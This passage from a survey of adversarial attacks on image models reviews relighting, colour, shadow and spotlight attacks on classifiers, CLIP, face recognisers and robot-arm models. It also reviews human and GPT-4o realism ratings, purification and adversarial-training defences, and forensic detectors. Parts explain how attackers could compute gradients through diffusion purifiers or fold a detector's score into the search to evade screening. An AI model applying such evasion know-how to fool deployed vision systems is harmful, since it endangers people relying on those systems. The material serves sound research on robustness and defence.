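SCOOTER's attacks all edit image files. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 32 people to rate how realistic three attacks on traffic signs looked. Two of the attacks imitate light. The third, their own AdvWT, uses an image generator to add rust, dirt, cracks and faded paint to a sign, and searches for damage that misleads a classifier. Participants saw ten groups of pictures, each with a real sign and one picture from each attack, and rated the realism of every picture from 1 to 5.

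| Picture | Average realism |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| AdvWT (damage) | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |

People found the shadows in Zhong and colleagues' attack less realistic than laser beams, although Zhong and colleagues had chosen shadows because they expected people to notice them less than lasers or projected patterns. Irshad and colleagues note that the shadows often have simpler shapes than real ones, which is consistent with the attack's use of plain triangles. The result shows that imitating a common phenomenon does not guarantee that an attack will look natural, though the study used computer-made shadows, and a photograph of a real shadow on a sign might have looked more realistic.

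AdvWT's average rating was half a point below that of real signs. Irshad and colleagues call this a close match, but their statistical test showed only that ratings were not the same for all four kinds of picture, and they did not test for equivalence. More than half of the participants had a background in computer vision, all were between 23 and 35, and the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals. They tested the reflected-light attack by Wang and colleagues on classifiers but did not ask people to rate it.

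An older paper, *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020), introduced AdvCam, which disguises an adversarial pattern as stains, snow or another natural style. In its study, 130 people viewed pictures one at a time and labelled each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". Across 1,953 answers, they chose "natural and realistic" for 80.7% of AdvCam's pictures, 77.3% of pictures with PGD noise of up to 16/255, and 19.0% of pictures with an obvious adversarial patch. The study has no ratings of real photographs to compare these figures with.

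Duan and colleagues conclude that AdvCam is as stealthy as the noise attack. Their figures support this, since AdvCam scored slightly higher and the standard errors were only about 1.5 points. But they don't report how often people accepted unaltered photographs. If that rate was 82%, people accepted AdvCam's pictures almost as often as real ones. If it was 98%, they rejected AdvCam's pictures roughly ten times as often.

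### The effect of telling people what to look for

SCOOTER recruited participants with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and had a leaderboard for those who judged the most pictures correctly. Because such prompts make people look harder than usual, SCOOTER's ratings probably overstate how often people would notice these attacks in daily life. This bias could matter a great deal for AdvPP's slightly warped backgrounds, though perhaps little for Natural Color Fool's glaring colours.

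Under SCOOTER's instructions, participants also had to count greyscale pictures, social-media filters and consistent but unusual colouring as modified. Many people would recognise a sepia portrait as edited without finding it suspicious. A low rating can therefore mean that a picture looks forged or merely that it looks filtered.

SCOOTER's instructions counted "unusual or unnatural coloring" as an edit, but they also included a note that artificial lighting can give real indoor photographs unnatural colours, with a yellowish picture as an example. Someone rating a relit kitchen would have to decide whether an orange glow came from an ordinary lamp or from an edit. SCOOTER offers no evidence on how people would decide, because it didn't include any relighting attacks.

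### Ratings of relit pictures

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* comes closer to testing whether people notice relighting. In a user study, 72 people rated how noticeable the artefacts in each picture were, from 1 to 5. For the relit portraits, 34.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 7.4% for the original photographs. Two noise-only attacks did much worse, at 61.1% and 74.1%.

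The study treats these figures as a sign that viewers generally accept changes of light. However, every attacked portrait had both new light and added noise, so the ratings do not show which change people noticed. The rivals' noise limit was also two and a half times as high, which may account for much of their disadvantage. A question about artefacts also directs attention to blotches and grain, so a portrait with clean but impossible light might get a good rating.

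Relit faces can deceive people even when no attack is involved. In *A Visual Representation for Editing Face Images* (2016), participants tried to pick the unedited picture from a pair and were often wrong about relit faces. Skilled viewers did significantly better, but the relighting sometimes deceived them too. An attacker would therefore need to know whether the likely viewer is a photo editor or a hurried guard. The study also used lighting chosen for its appearance, whereas an adversarial search selects lighting for its effect on a model.

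Asking people which relit picture they prefer can also mislead. *Lasagna* (2023), a paper on a relighting method, reports that online workers often favoured pictures almost identical to the input over pictures with valid new lighting. The researchers concluded that people need training to judge relighting, and turned to three evaluators with a computer-science background. In a similar survey of adversarial images, an attack could be preferred because it barely changed the light.

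*TokenLight* (2026), a more recent study of relighting, adjusted the exposure of all its pictures so that people would not choose one for its brightness. Its 18 participants judged which of two pictures better matched a target light, and considered artefacts only to break ties. This is a useful test of whether a program follows instructions, but a picture can match the requested light and still look false. The exposure adjustment would be worth copying in a study of adversarial relighting, because people might otherwise rate a picture poorly for being dark, even if its shadows were convincing.

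## Whether automatic defences catch relit images

An operator who cannot have a person check every image may rely on software. Some defences clean an image before the model receives it, while others screen images for signs of editing or train the model to resist attacks. Researchers developed most of them for small noise or AI-generated pictures, and there is little direct evidence of how well they handle relit photographs.

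### Why a change of light survives smoothing

The noise in a norm-bounded attack often changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas lighting usually changes slowly across a picture. Suppose the pixels of a grey wall all have a value of 100, and an attacker adds noise that turns them into 104, 96, 104, 96 and so on. A filter that averages neighbouring pairs brings every pixel back to 100. If a lamp raises every pixel to 150 instead, the filter leaves them all at 150.

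JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as an average brightness plus a set of patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the fine patterns heavily, so faint noise tends to disappear, but it stores the average brightness quite accurately. The brighter wall therefore survives compression. A hard-edged shadow has fine detail along its edge, but blurring that edge leaves the inside as dark as before.

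Diffusion purification is a more elaborate way to clean an image. The best-known version is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds random noise to the incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × random noise

Here a sets how much of the image remains. If a is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise typically moves a pixel by about 57 of the 255 brightness levels. This hides an attacker's four-level change to single pixels, and the diffusion model then fills in fine detail typical of an ordinary picture. But over a patch of 400 pixels the random noise averages out to about three levels. A lamp that brightened the patch by 50 levels still makes it about 45 levels brighter in the noisy image, so the diffusion model will probably restore a bright patch.

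According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), purification is meant to move an adversarial image back towards natural ones. A convincingly relit photograph already resembles a natural image, which leaves the purifier little to correct. DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, did much better than earlier methods against several strong attacks, according to its developers. They acknowledge that it cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour, and that it is too slow for real-time tasks, which would rule it out for a moving car.

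An attacker who knows about the purifier can plan for it. The survey describes attacks that break diffusion defences by computing gradients through the whole noise-removal process, one segment at a time to save memory. LightD already computes gradients through IC-Light, so its search could also compute them through a purifier.

LightD may be the relighting attack most vulnerable to smoothing or purification. Its free changes to the lighting image may work by altering textures in the photograph, which these defences could partly undo. A filter has much less to remove when the attack uses a smooth lightness curve, as ALA does.

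### Tests of image cleaning

Huang and colleagues argue for ALA partly on the grounds that denoising can remove norm-bounded noise, because that noise varies so rapidly. They report no tests of denoising on ALA's own images and leave defences to future work. Yang and colleagues report no defence tests for LightD, and Liu and colleagues include none in their main experiments on ITA. The claim that relit images survive denoising therefore rests on reasoning about how denoising filters work.

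The closest measurements come from Natural Color Fool, which recolours the regions of a picture. Yuan and colleagues, who developed it, optimised pictures against one classifier, Inception-v3, then cleaned them in various ways and tested them on another, VGG-19. Among the cleaning methods, ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network, and NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The last column gives the errors on attacked images minus those on clean images.

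| Cleaning before VGG-19 | Errors on clean images | Errors on attacked images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% | 46.3 points |
| JPEG | 17.4% | 62.6% | 45.2 points |
| NRP | 16.8% | 66.2% | 49.4 points |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 73.5% | 45.3 points |
| Conversion to greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 11.2 points |

JPEG, NRP and ComDefend seem to have done almost nothing about the recolouring and to have damaged every picture they processed. Yuan and colleagues conclude instead that several of these defences made the attack more successful. VGG-19 did make more errors on attacked images after JPEG, NRP or ComDefend than without them, but it also made more errors on clean images, and the gap between the two error rates hardly changed. The damage is visible in Yuan and colleagues' examples, where JPEG and NRP blurred the feathers that identify an egret and ComDefend added repeating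 patterns.

Greyscale conversion removed about three-quarters of the attack's effect, because it discards the colour that the attack changes. It also more than doubled the errors on clean images. It would not help against ALA, since a greyscale picture keeps the lightness that ALA changes. An equivalent defence against lighting attacks would have to discard or standardise brightness, which most vision models rely on to find edges and shapes.

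### Training against small noise

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. For every training picture, the developer searches for the most damaging change within a limit and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over w the average of [max L(f_w(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

Here w stands for the model's parameters, and ε is often 4/255. A lighting change that shifts pixels by 50 levels is far outside this limit, so the training never covers it. The model may still handle it if what it learns about small changes carries over to large ones.

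The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. In the SCOOTER study, Fazlija and colleagues tested attacks on a model adversarially trained at 4/255. They report that Natural Color Fool still fooled it on 92% of photographs, while the older hue shift succeeded on only 14% and AdvPP, which makes milder changes with a diffusion model, on 8%. Yuan and colleagues measured error rates of 78% to 93% when they ran the hue shift directly against four ordinary classifiers. The two studies used different pictures and counted errors differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training gave some protection against the hue shift. None of these attacks relights a scene, and the results vary too much to predict how well a relighting attack would work.

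Earlier work on generated images found the same weakness. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), images made from scratch fooled an adversarially trained classifier more than 84% of the time. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), however, found that training on unrestricted examples was an effective defence against them and also improved accuracy on clean images, whereas training on norm-bounded noise usually lowers it. According to the paper, its generated examples are useful extra training data because they look realistic. Relit photographs might have the same benefit, but perhaps only if they are believable.

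### GPT-4o as a screen

A general-purpose vision-language model could screen for suspicious images instead of a person. Fazlija and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They adapted the instructions for their human raters, showed the model one picture at a time and asked only for a rating from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Screening an attack's pictures this way would cost at most about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

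They counted a real photograph as correctly judged if its rating was positive, and an attacked one if its rating was negative.

| Pictures | Mean rating | Correctly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 96% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90% |
| Hue shift | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o did well on the three colour attacks and on DiffAttack. It was weakest on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. It rated AdvPP's pictures as real on average, although people rated them as modified.

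Even a screen that correctly passes 96% of real photographs can hold back far more genuine pictures than adversarial ones. Suppose a website receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are adversarial. A screen with the study's error rates would catch about 95 of the adversarial pictures if they resembled Natural Color Fool's, or 29 if they resembled AdvPP's, but it could also hold back as many as 4,200 genuine photographs. Ordinary uploads would probably cause more false alarms than the study's tidy photographs did.

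SCOOTER did not include relit images. GPT-4o's success on the three diffusion attacks varied too widely, from 29% to 89%, to support a forecast for ITA and LightD. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They asked GPT-4o to rate ITA's pictures on a four-point scale, based on how natural each picture looked, whether it was physically consistent and how likely it was to be adversarial. Clean photographs averaged 3.65, and pictures relit with optimised lamps averaged between 2.11 and 2.17, depending on the victim model.

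A gap this large suggests that GPT-4o could separate many of ITA's pictures from their originals. However, pictures that IC-Light relit under random lamps also scored poorly, between 2.24 and 2.56, so relighting without the attack accounts for 71% to 94% of the fall. GPT-4o therefore seems to have responded mainly to the relighting and much less to the attack. A screen based on these ratings would also flag many portraits that people had relit for fun. Liu and colleagues report averages but no cut-off, so we don't know what share of attacked pictures the screen would catch. A current model might do much better or worse than GPT-4o.

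### Forensic tests of light and shadow

An examiner can check whether the shadows in a photograph are consistent with its lighting. A straight line from a point on a shadow through the point that cast it should lead to the light source. If a scene has one small light source, all such lines should meet at a single point, which may lie outside the frame. In an edited scene, they may not. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for human viewers, gives the example of three girls whose shadows fall underneath and slightly behind them while the shadow of a nearby tree falls to its left. The guide says that shadows from the sun should be parallel, which is true on level ground. But perspective can make parallel shadows converge in the picture, so checking where the lines meet is more reliable.

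Several detectors use such rules as instructions for a language model that examines images. The instructions in *FakeShield* (2024) state that everything in a picture should be under the same light and that a mismatch may mean someone has combined or modified images. *ClueAegis* (2026) adds separate programs that find the shadows and outline the objects, so the detector can check whether objects, light and shadows are consistent.

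These checks should affect each type of relighting differently. ARA changes the shading on a face but leaves the original shadows in place. If the nose casts a shadow to the right, the light must come from the left, so new shading that brightens the right side of the face contradicts the shadow. An examiner could also estimate the nine lighting coefficients for each face in a group photograph, and a relit face would stand out if the others had kept their original lighting. ALA does not move shadows, so it would pass a test of shadow direction, although its reversed greys could make a shadow brighter than the sunlit ground beside it.

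IC-Light draws new shadows without calculating where they should fall, so ITA's and LightD's pictures may contain geometric errors. A forensic test might catch these, but it would need clear shadows from identifiable objects, which many pictures lack. In a room with several lamps, the lines joining shadows to the objects that cast them can also fail to meet at a single point, even in an unedited picture. An attack that uses a real lamp should pass the test because its shadows are physically correct, unless the test wrongly assumes a single light source.

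Detectors also differ in what they count as fake. The instructions in *MIRAGE* (2025) list conflicting light sources and wrong shadows as signs of a fake, but they count professionally edited photos as real if they look natural and believable. A successful ALA picture would count as real under that rule, even if the detector recognised that someone had adjusted its brightness.

### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

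Other detectors look for traces of the software that produced an image. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025) describes one that adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model reconstruct it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. It repeats this at four noise strengths, from 0.15 to 0.90. AI-generated images tend to change gradually as the noise increases, because they already resemble what the diffusion model would produce. Real photographs often change more abruptly at high noise levels. A simple statistical classifier uses these measurements to separate the two.

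A detector that looks for traces of diffusion models might flag images from ITA and LightD, since all of them have passed through IC-Light. It would find no such trace in images made with ARA's shading formula or ALA's lightness curve, or in photographs of scenes lit by a real lamp. IC-Light keeps much of the original photograph, so its images may carry less of the trace than fully generated ones. Only a test could show whether enough remains to detect.

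No published study appears to have tried either a shadow test or an AI-image detector on adversarially relit pictures. *Veritas* (2025), a study of deepfake detection, comes close. It includes a picture from IC-Light among its fake faces, and one of its sample explanations cites inconsistent lighting, texture and background as evidence of forgery. However, it does not present the picture as an attack on a recogniser.

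A study of whether detectors catch adversarially relit images would need ordinary IC-Light pictures as a control. If a detector flagged both equally often, it would be detecting the editing tool, and would be useful only where all AI editing is forbidden. A passport office could reject every picture edited with a diffusion model, but a social network whose users relight their own portraits could not. An attacker could also add the detector's score to the search objective to avoid lighting that triggers the detector, as ITA already does to avoid large LPIPS distances.

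### Early results from training on varied light

Developers can also train a model on pictures with altered lighting. In the formula for adversarial training, this means replacing the set of small pixel changes with a set of lighting changes. Few developers search for the worst lighting in the set at every step, because picking one at random takes much less computation.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on 12,000 pictures, half of them generated by ALA, and then tested it on photographs with ordinary lightness corruptions that it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. They do not report whether the fine-tuned model resisted a fresh ALA attack, or whether random lightness curves would have helped as much.

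In 2024, Jain and colleagues tested such training more widely with their fixed brightness patterns. They altered 80% of the training pictures with ten patterns at various strengths, then tested at a slightly greater strength. Most of the test patterns had appeared in training, but a dark circular one had not. The table shows VGG16's accuracy under two patterns as a share of its accuracy on unaltered images, calculated from the published percentage changes.

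| Test images | Pattern | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | Vertical stripes, used in training | 34% | 95% |
| CIFAR10, 10 classes | Dark circular pattern, not used in training | 28% | 53% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Vertical stripes, used in training | 11% | 88% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Dark circular pattern, not used in training | 13% | 37% |

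The model improved far more on the pattern it was trained on. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the circular pattern darkens parts of the picture by up to 202 of the 255 brightness levels, which destroys information that no training could recover. Still, near-complete recovery on patterns used in training is weak evidence that the model can withstand an attacker who can search for new ones.

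### FLARE's spotlight attack on robot arms

In July 2026, Watanabe and colleagues examined what a model learns from this kind of training. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Their attack, FLARE, shines one fixed spotlight on the robot's workspace. Six numbers describe the light: three for colour and one each for intensity, height and beam width.

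The attack is black-box. It runs the robot in a simulator and scores each light by how far the arm strays from its normal path:

score = average distance from the normal path + 2 × distance at the end + 5 if the task fails

The search tries 50 random lights, then 250 more, mostly with settings similar to those that have scored well. It uses the same light for many tasks, so the result is a general-purpose disruptive light.

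Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA, a small robot model, on three sets of simulated tasks, with 500 attempts per set. The table shows how often the robot completed its task. "Varied training" means the researchers randomly changed the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images.

| Task set | Training | Normal light | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
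| Spatial | Standard | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Spatial | Varied | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | Standard | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Object | Varied | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long tasks | Standard | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Long tasks | Varied | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

Random spotlights caused between 62% and 91% of the standard model's losses, so most of the weakness depends little on optimising the light. Watanabe and colleagues agree, attributing the failures to poor generalisation rather than a flaw that only a skilled attacker could exploit. Optimised light also reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model, from 84% to 1.6% on the spatial tasks and to about 10% or 11% on the other two sets.

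Varied training seemed to solve the problem, since the optimised light did no more harm to the retrained model than random light, apart from a two-point difference on the long tasks. A search against the retrained model may have found no weakness, or the light may have been optimised against the standard model instead. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt while the robot is working.

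### The loss of colour sensitivity

The researchers then gave both models greyscale images. The standard model's success rate fell to between 0% and 10%. The retrained model had learned to ignore colour, so it did about as well as it had on colour images, with success rates of 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% on the three task sets.

Training caused the problem by rotating hues by up to half the colour wheel in either direction, so a red ball could appear green or blue while the instruction still contained the word "red". This made colour uninformative, and the model did better by relying on shape and position. The simulated tasks did not expose the problem because they rarely require a robot to distinguish objects that differ only in colour.

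Watanabe and colleagues exposed it with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball into a bin. In the other, it had to pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also tested their method, ChromaGuard, which varies everything except hue during training. The table shows SmolVLA's success rates over 40 attempts at the one-ball task and 80 at the two-ball task in each condition.

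| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Varied, including hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Training with varied hue protected the robot in the one-ball task, where colour did not matter. When the robot had to choose a ball by colour, the same training reduced its success in normal light to 48.8%, about what it would achieve by choosing at random and always completing the movement. Picking the wrong ball caused 90% of its failures. A developer who tested only the one-ball task would have missed this drop.

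ChromaGuard avoided this loss with SmolVLA, but the results were less encouraging for π0.5, another robot model. On the one-ball task under the spotlight, ChromaGuard raised π0.5's success rate from 25% to 77.5%. On the two-ball task, π0.5 with ChromaGuard succeeded only 51% of the time in normal light and 55% under attack. With standard training it had succeeded 47.5% of the time in normal light, so it could barely distinguish the balls to begin with. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its original training is the cause. The evidence that ChromaGuard preserves colour vision therefore comes mainly from SmolVLA.

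It is also unclear why ChromaGuard works, since the attacking lamp was red, green or blue and the training never shifted hue. Wide changes in brightness seem to matter most. Success on the two-ball task under the spotlight fell to 60% when the researchers kept brightness fixed as well as hue, and to 45% when they narrowed the range of brightness and saturation. The cameras' automatic white balance may also have removed some of the lamp's colour.

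Keeping hue fixed protects only tasks that depend on hue. Red and pink differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies. When the robot had to choose between red and pink objects, ChromaGuard succeeded 82.5% of the time in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, better than either alternative. But in every failure under the spotlight, the robot picked the wrong colour. A developer who trains a model to withstand changes in some property should check tasks that depend on that property. For instance, a model trained to disregard brightness might struggle to tell whether a warning lamp is on.

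ChromaGuard changes whole images without moving the light source, so it does not teach a model about new shadows or highlights. Training on pictures relit by IC-Light might do so. ITA takes about 0.6 seconds to relight a picture, so one graphics card could relight 100,000 training photographs once each, under random lamps, in about 17 hours. A full search on each photograph would take more than seven years. Random lamps caused much of ITA's damage to CLIP, so the faster option is worth trying. The test would have to run a new search against the retrained model and check that the model had not merely learned to recognise IC-Light's repainting.

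## The trade-off between attack strength and plausibility

Attackers can usually fool a model more often if they accept less plausible pictures. In the extreme case, they can make almost any model fail by darkening a photograph until nothing is visible, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the pictures look like. How much plausibility attackers give up varies widely between attacks, and some attacks are both weak and easy to spot.

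### Loosening the limit

Let A(x′) measure how badly the victim model errs on an altered picture x′, and let D(x′) measure how altered the picture looks to someone who sees it alone. The attacker's problem is to

maximise A(x′) over all x′ that keep the content and have D(x′) ≤ k

where k is the limit on suspicion. Write best(k) for the highest A that any permitted picture reaches. Raising k from 1 to 2 permits new pictures and rules out none, so the attacker can still submit the picture that was best before. Therefore best(2) is at least as high as best(1), and a graph of best(k) can rise or stay flat as k grows but never fall.

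This argument covers the best possible picture, which a real search may not find. A looser limit gives the search more pictures to explore, so with a fixed number of steps it may end with a weaker attack. The argument also applies only to the model the search optimises against. A tighter limit may happen to favour pictures that transfer better to other models.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* combines relighting with noise on the grounds that more kinds of change give the attacker more images to choose from. The combination is guaranteed to be at least as strong as noise alone only if some lighting setting leaves the portrait unchanged. The attack holds two of its lighting coefficients fixed, so it may not be able to reproduce the original lighting.

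### Penalties instead of limits

Many attacks replace the limit with a weighted penalty:

maximise A(x′) − λ × D(x′)

The weight λ sets how much strength the attacker will give up to reduce suspicion by one unit. The picture with the highest total is the strongest at its level of suspicion, because a stronger picture that was no more suspicious would have a higher total.

A penalty can miss good compromises that a limit would find. Suppose only three pictures are available. The unaltered one has D = 0 and A = 0, a mild change has D = 1 and A = 0.4, and a drastic one has D = 2 and A = 1. With a limit of k = 1, the attacker picks the mild change. With a penalty, the attacker picks the picture with the highest A − λD, which is 0 for the unaltered picture, 0.4 − λ for the mild change and 1 − 2λ for the drastic one. The mild change beats the unaltered picture only if λ is below 0.4, and beats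 the drastic one only if λ is above 0.6. No λ meets both conditions, so as the attacker lowers λ, the choice switches directly from the unaltered picture to the drastic one.

A penalty also may not prevent extreme results. The face-swapping attack charges each lighting coefficient that leaves its typical range

1 − exp(−z² / 2)

where z is the coefficient's distance from the average in the training portraits, in standard deviations. The charge is 0.86 at a distance of 2 and 0.99 at 3, but it can never exceed 1. Once a coefficient is three standard deviations out, moving it to ten costs only another 0.01. The attack weighs these charges against the summed similarity scores of eight face recognisers, so a tiny gain on each recogniser would pay for a far stranger light.

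Liu and colleagues chose the weight of ITA's LPIPS penalty by comparing example pictures. Measuring attack success and naturalness at several weights would have shown how much weaker ITA's attack becomes as its pictures look more natural.

### Attacks that are both weak and conspicuous

The graph of best(k) is an upper limit, and a particular attack may fall well below it. If one attack fools the model more often than another and its pictures also look less altered, it dominates the other, whose more visible changes have not made it more effective.

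*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing attacks at the same perturbation limit can hide the trade-off between strength and plausibility. It studies norm-bounded attacks that transfer between image classifiers. At the usual limit of 16/255, plain PGD stayed closer to the clean images than OPS did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.155 against 0.293, but it succeeded only 32% of the time, against 96% for OPS. When Dai and colleagues lowered the limits of the stronger attacks until those attacks also succeeded 32% of the time, they scored better than PGD on the image-quality measures.

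Attacks designed for stealth also differed in LPIPS distance, by up to nearly eightfold, when their success rates were matched. At about 63% success in another experiment, PS Attack had a distance of 0.320, CAME had 0.156, and a modified version of OPS had 0.042.

The modification discourages the search from changing many pixel values by the maximum allowed amount. It penalizes the largest change and keeps a running correction that mainly counteracts the largest changes so far. Adding it to MI-FGSM, a standard transfer attack, reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised the success rate, from 42.9% to 44.2%, so a better search can improve both plausibility and attack strength.

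Dai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between transfer and imperceptibility is not intrinsic and comes from comparing attacks at a single limit. Their evidence supports this for comparisons between different attacks, since a stronger method need not look worse. But each attack had to make larger changes to succeed more often, so an attacker who has already chosen the best method still faces a trade-off. The study relies entirely on software scores, and Dai and colleagues name human studies as the natural next step.

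People see large differences between attacks that share a perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues, who attack commercial vision-language models with faint noise, showed ten participants 40 pictures each, ten from each of four attacks with a limit of 16/255. Each participant had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the other two attacks. Because participants had to pick exactly half, these percentages show which attacks looked more altered than others, but not how often a viewer would become suspicious.

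### How much naturalness ITA's search costs

Liu and colleagues measured both the plausibility and the strength of lighting attacks. The table gives the average naturalness score that GPT-4o assigned on a four-point scale, followed by CLIP's accuracy. Hsiao and colleagues built the light spot attack, and Zhong and colleagues built the shadow attack, both for traffic signs.

| Victim model | Clean | Random lamps | Optimised lamps | Light spot | Shadow |
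|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 3.65, 97% | 2.56, 71% | 2.11, 46% | 2.32, 94% | 2.11, 84% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.65, 98% | 2.24, 81% | 2.15, 64% | 2.14, 97% | 1.91, 82% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 3.65, 98% | 2.48, 93% | 2.17, 84% | 2.16, 97% | 2.03, 95% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.65, 93% | 2.33, 67% | 2.15, 51% | 2.07, 93% | 1.78, 79% |

On OpenCLIP, random relighting lowered naturalness by 1.09 points and accuracy by 26 points. The search then lowered naturalness by only another 0.45 points and accuracy by another 25. Most of the loss in naturalness therefore came before any optimisation, and the search reduced naturalness less than half as much per point of accuracy lost as random relighting did.

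The pattern is even stronger in the other three models, where random lamps account for at least 79% of the lost naturalness. An attacker who wanted more natural pictures would therefore gain more from a better relighting program than from a gentler search.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Random lamps do not depend on the victim model, so their pictures should score about the same in every row, yet their averages range from 2.24 to 2.56. That spread is larger than the drop in score caused by the search on three of the four models. Averaged over the rows, random lamps score 2.40 and optimised ones 2.15, so relighting itself accounts for roughly 83% of the total drop.

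Liu and colleagues observe that naturalness generally falls as accuracy falls. This holds when moving from random to optimised lamps, but not across the attacks in general. On OpenCLIP, the light spot scored 2.32 for naturalness, well below random lamps, yet left accuracy at 94%. On all four models, random lamps scored higher for naturalness than both the light spot and the shadow, and also reduced accuracy more.

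All these scores are averages over every picture, including those that failed to fool CLIP, so they do not show whether the pictures that fooled it were the least natural. GPT-4o is also a doubtful substitute for human viewers, since in SCOOTER it rated one attack's pictures as real on average, while people did not.

### Success rates and human ratings in SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues also report how often SCOOTER's six attacks fooled the victim model. The table shows these success rates alongside the human ratings, where −2 means definitely modified and +2 means definitely real. It ranks the attacks twice, by success rate and by how altered their images looked, and d is the difference between each attack's two ranks.

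| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating | Rank by success | Rank by looking altered | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hue shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Fazlija and colleagues write that success "does not correlate with the imperceptibility of the modifications". Their own figures suggest otherwise. Spearman's rank correlation for n attacks is

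ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here the sum is 6 and n is 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. Attacks that fooled the model more often had a strong tendency to look more altered. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that high success "does not align with high imperceptibility", so they may have meant only that a strong attack is not necessarily stealthy, which is what we would expect from a trade-off.

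Six points are very few, however. Of the 720 ways to order six attacks, 42 would give a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 42/720, or 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the attacks are instead ranked by the gap between the ratings of real and attacked pictures, ACA and the hue shift change places and the correlation falls to 0.71, with a p-value of 0.14.

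Including a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, raises the correlation to 0.89 and lowers the p-value to 0.012. The attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time, and its pictures got almost exactly the same average rating as AdvPP's. But it has no access to the victim model, so its success rate is not strictly comparable with those of the other six.

Part of the correlation may come from which pictures people rated. SCOOTER collected ratings only for pictures that had fooled the model. AdvPP worked on 8% of the photographs, and a small change may have been enough for many of these. Natural Color Fool worked on nearly all the photographs, including ones that the model recognised easily. It would be fairer to compare ratings of pictures that every attack had made from the same photographs.

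Only cAdv clearly does not fit the trade-off, since DiffAttack and ACA both fooled the model more often and looked less altered. Each of the other five attacks succeeded more often than every attack that people rated above it. However, the drop in rating that came with extra success varied widely. ACA succeeded three times as often as the hue shift, but its average rating was only 0.09 lower.

Within each attack, Fazlija and colleagues also counted how many of four other models each picture fooled and compared this count with the picture's human rating. The correlations were all weak, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. This is poor evidence against a trade-off because there was little variation in attack strength: every picture had already fooled the original victim, and 92% of the hue shift's pictures fooled none of the four other models. The test also compared different photographs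 attacked with the same settings, rather than the same photograph attacked under looser limits.

### Moving one attack along its curve

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because it varies a single setting of one attack, TAIG, which adds noise to a portrait. When TAIG could change each pixel value by up to about 5/255, it disrupted face swapping 12% of the time. Raising the limit to about 13/255 increased this to 49% but left more visible noise.

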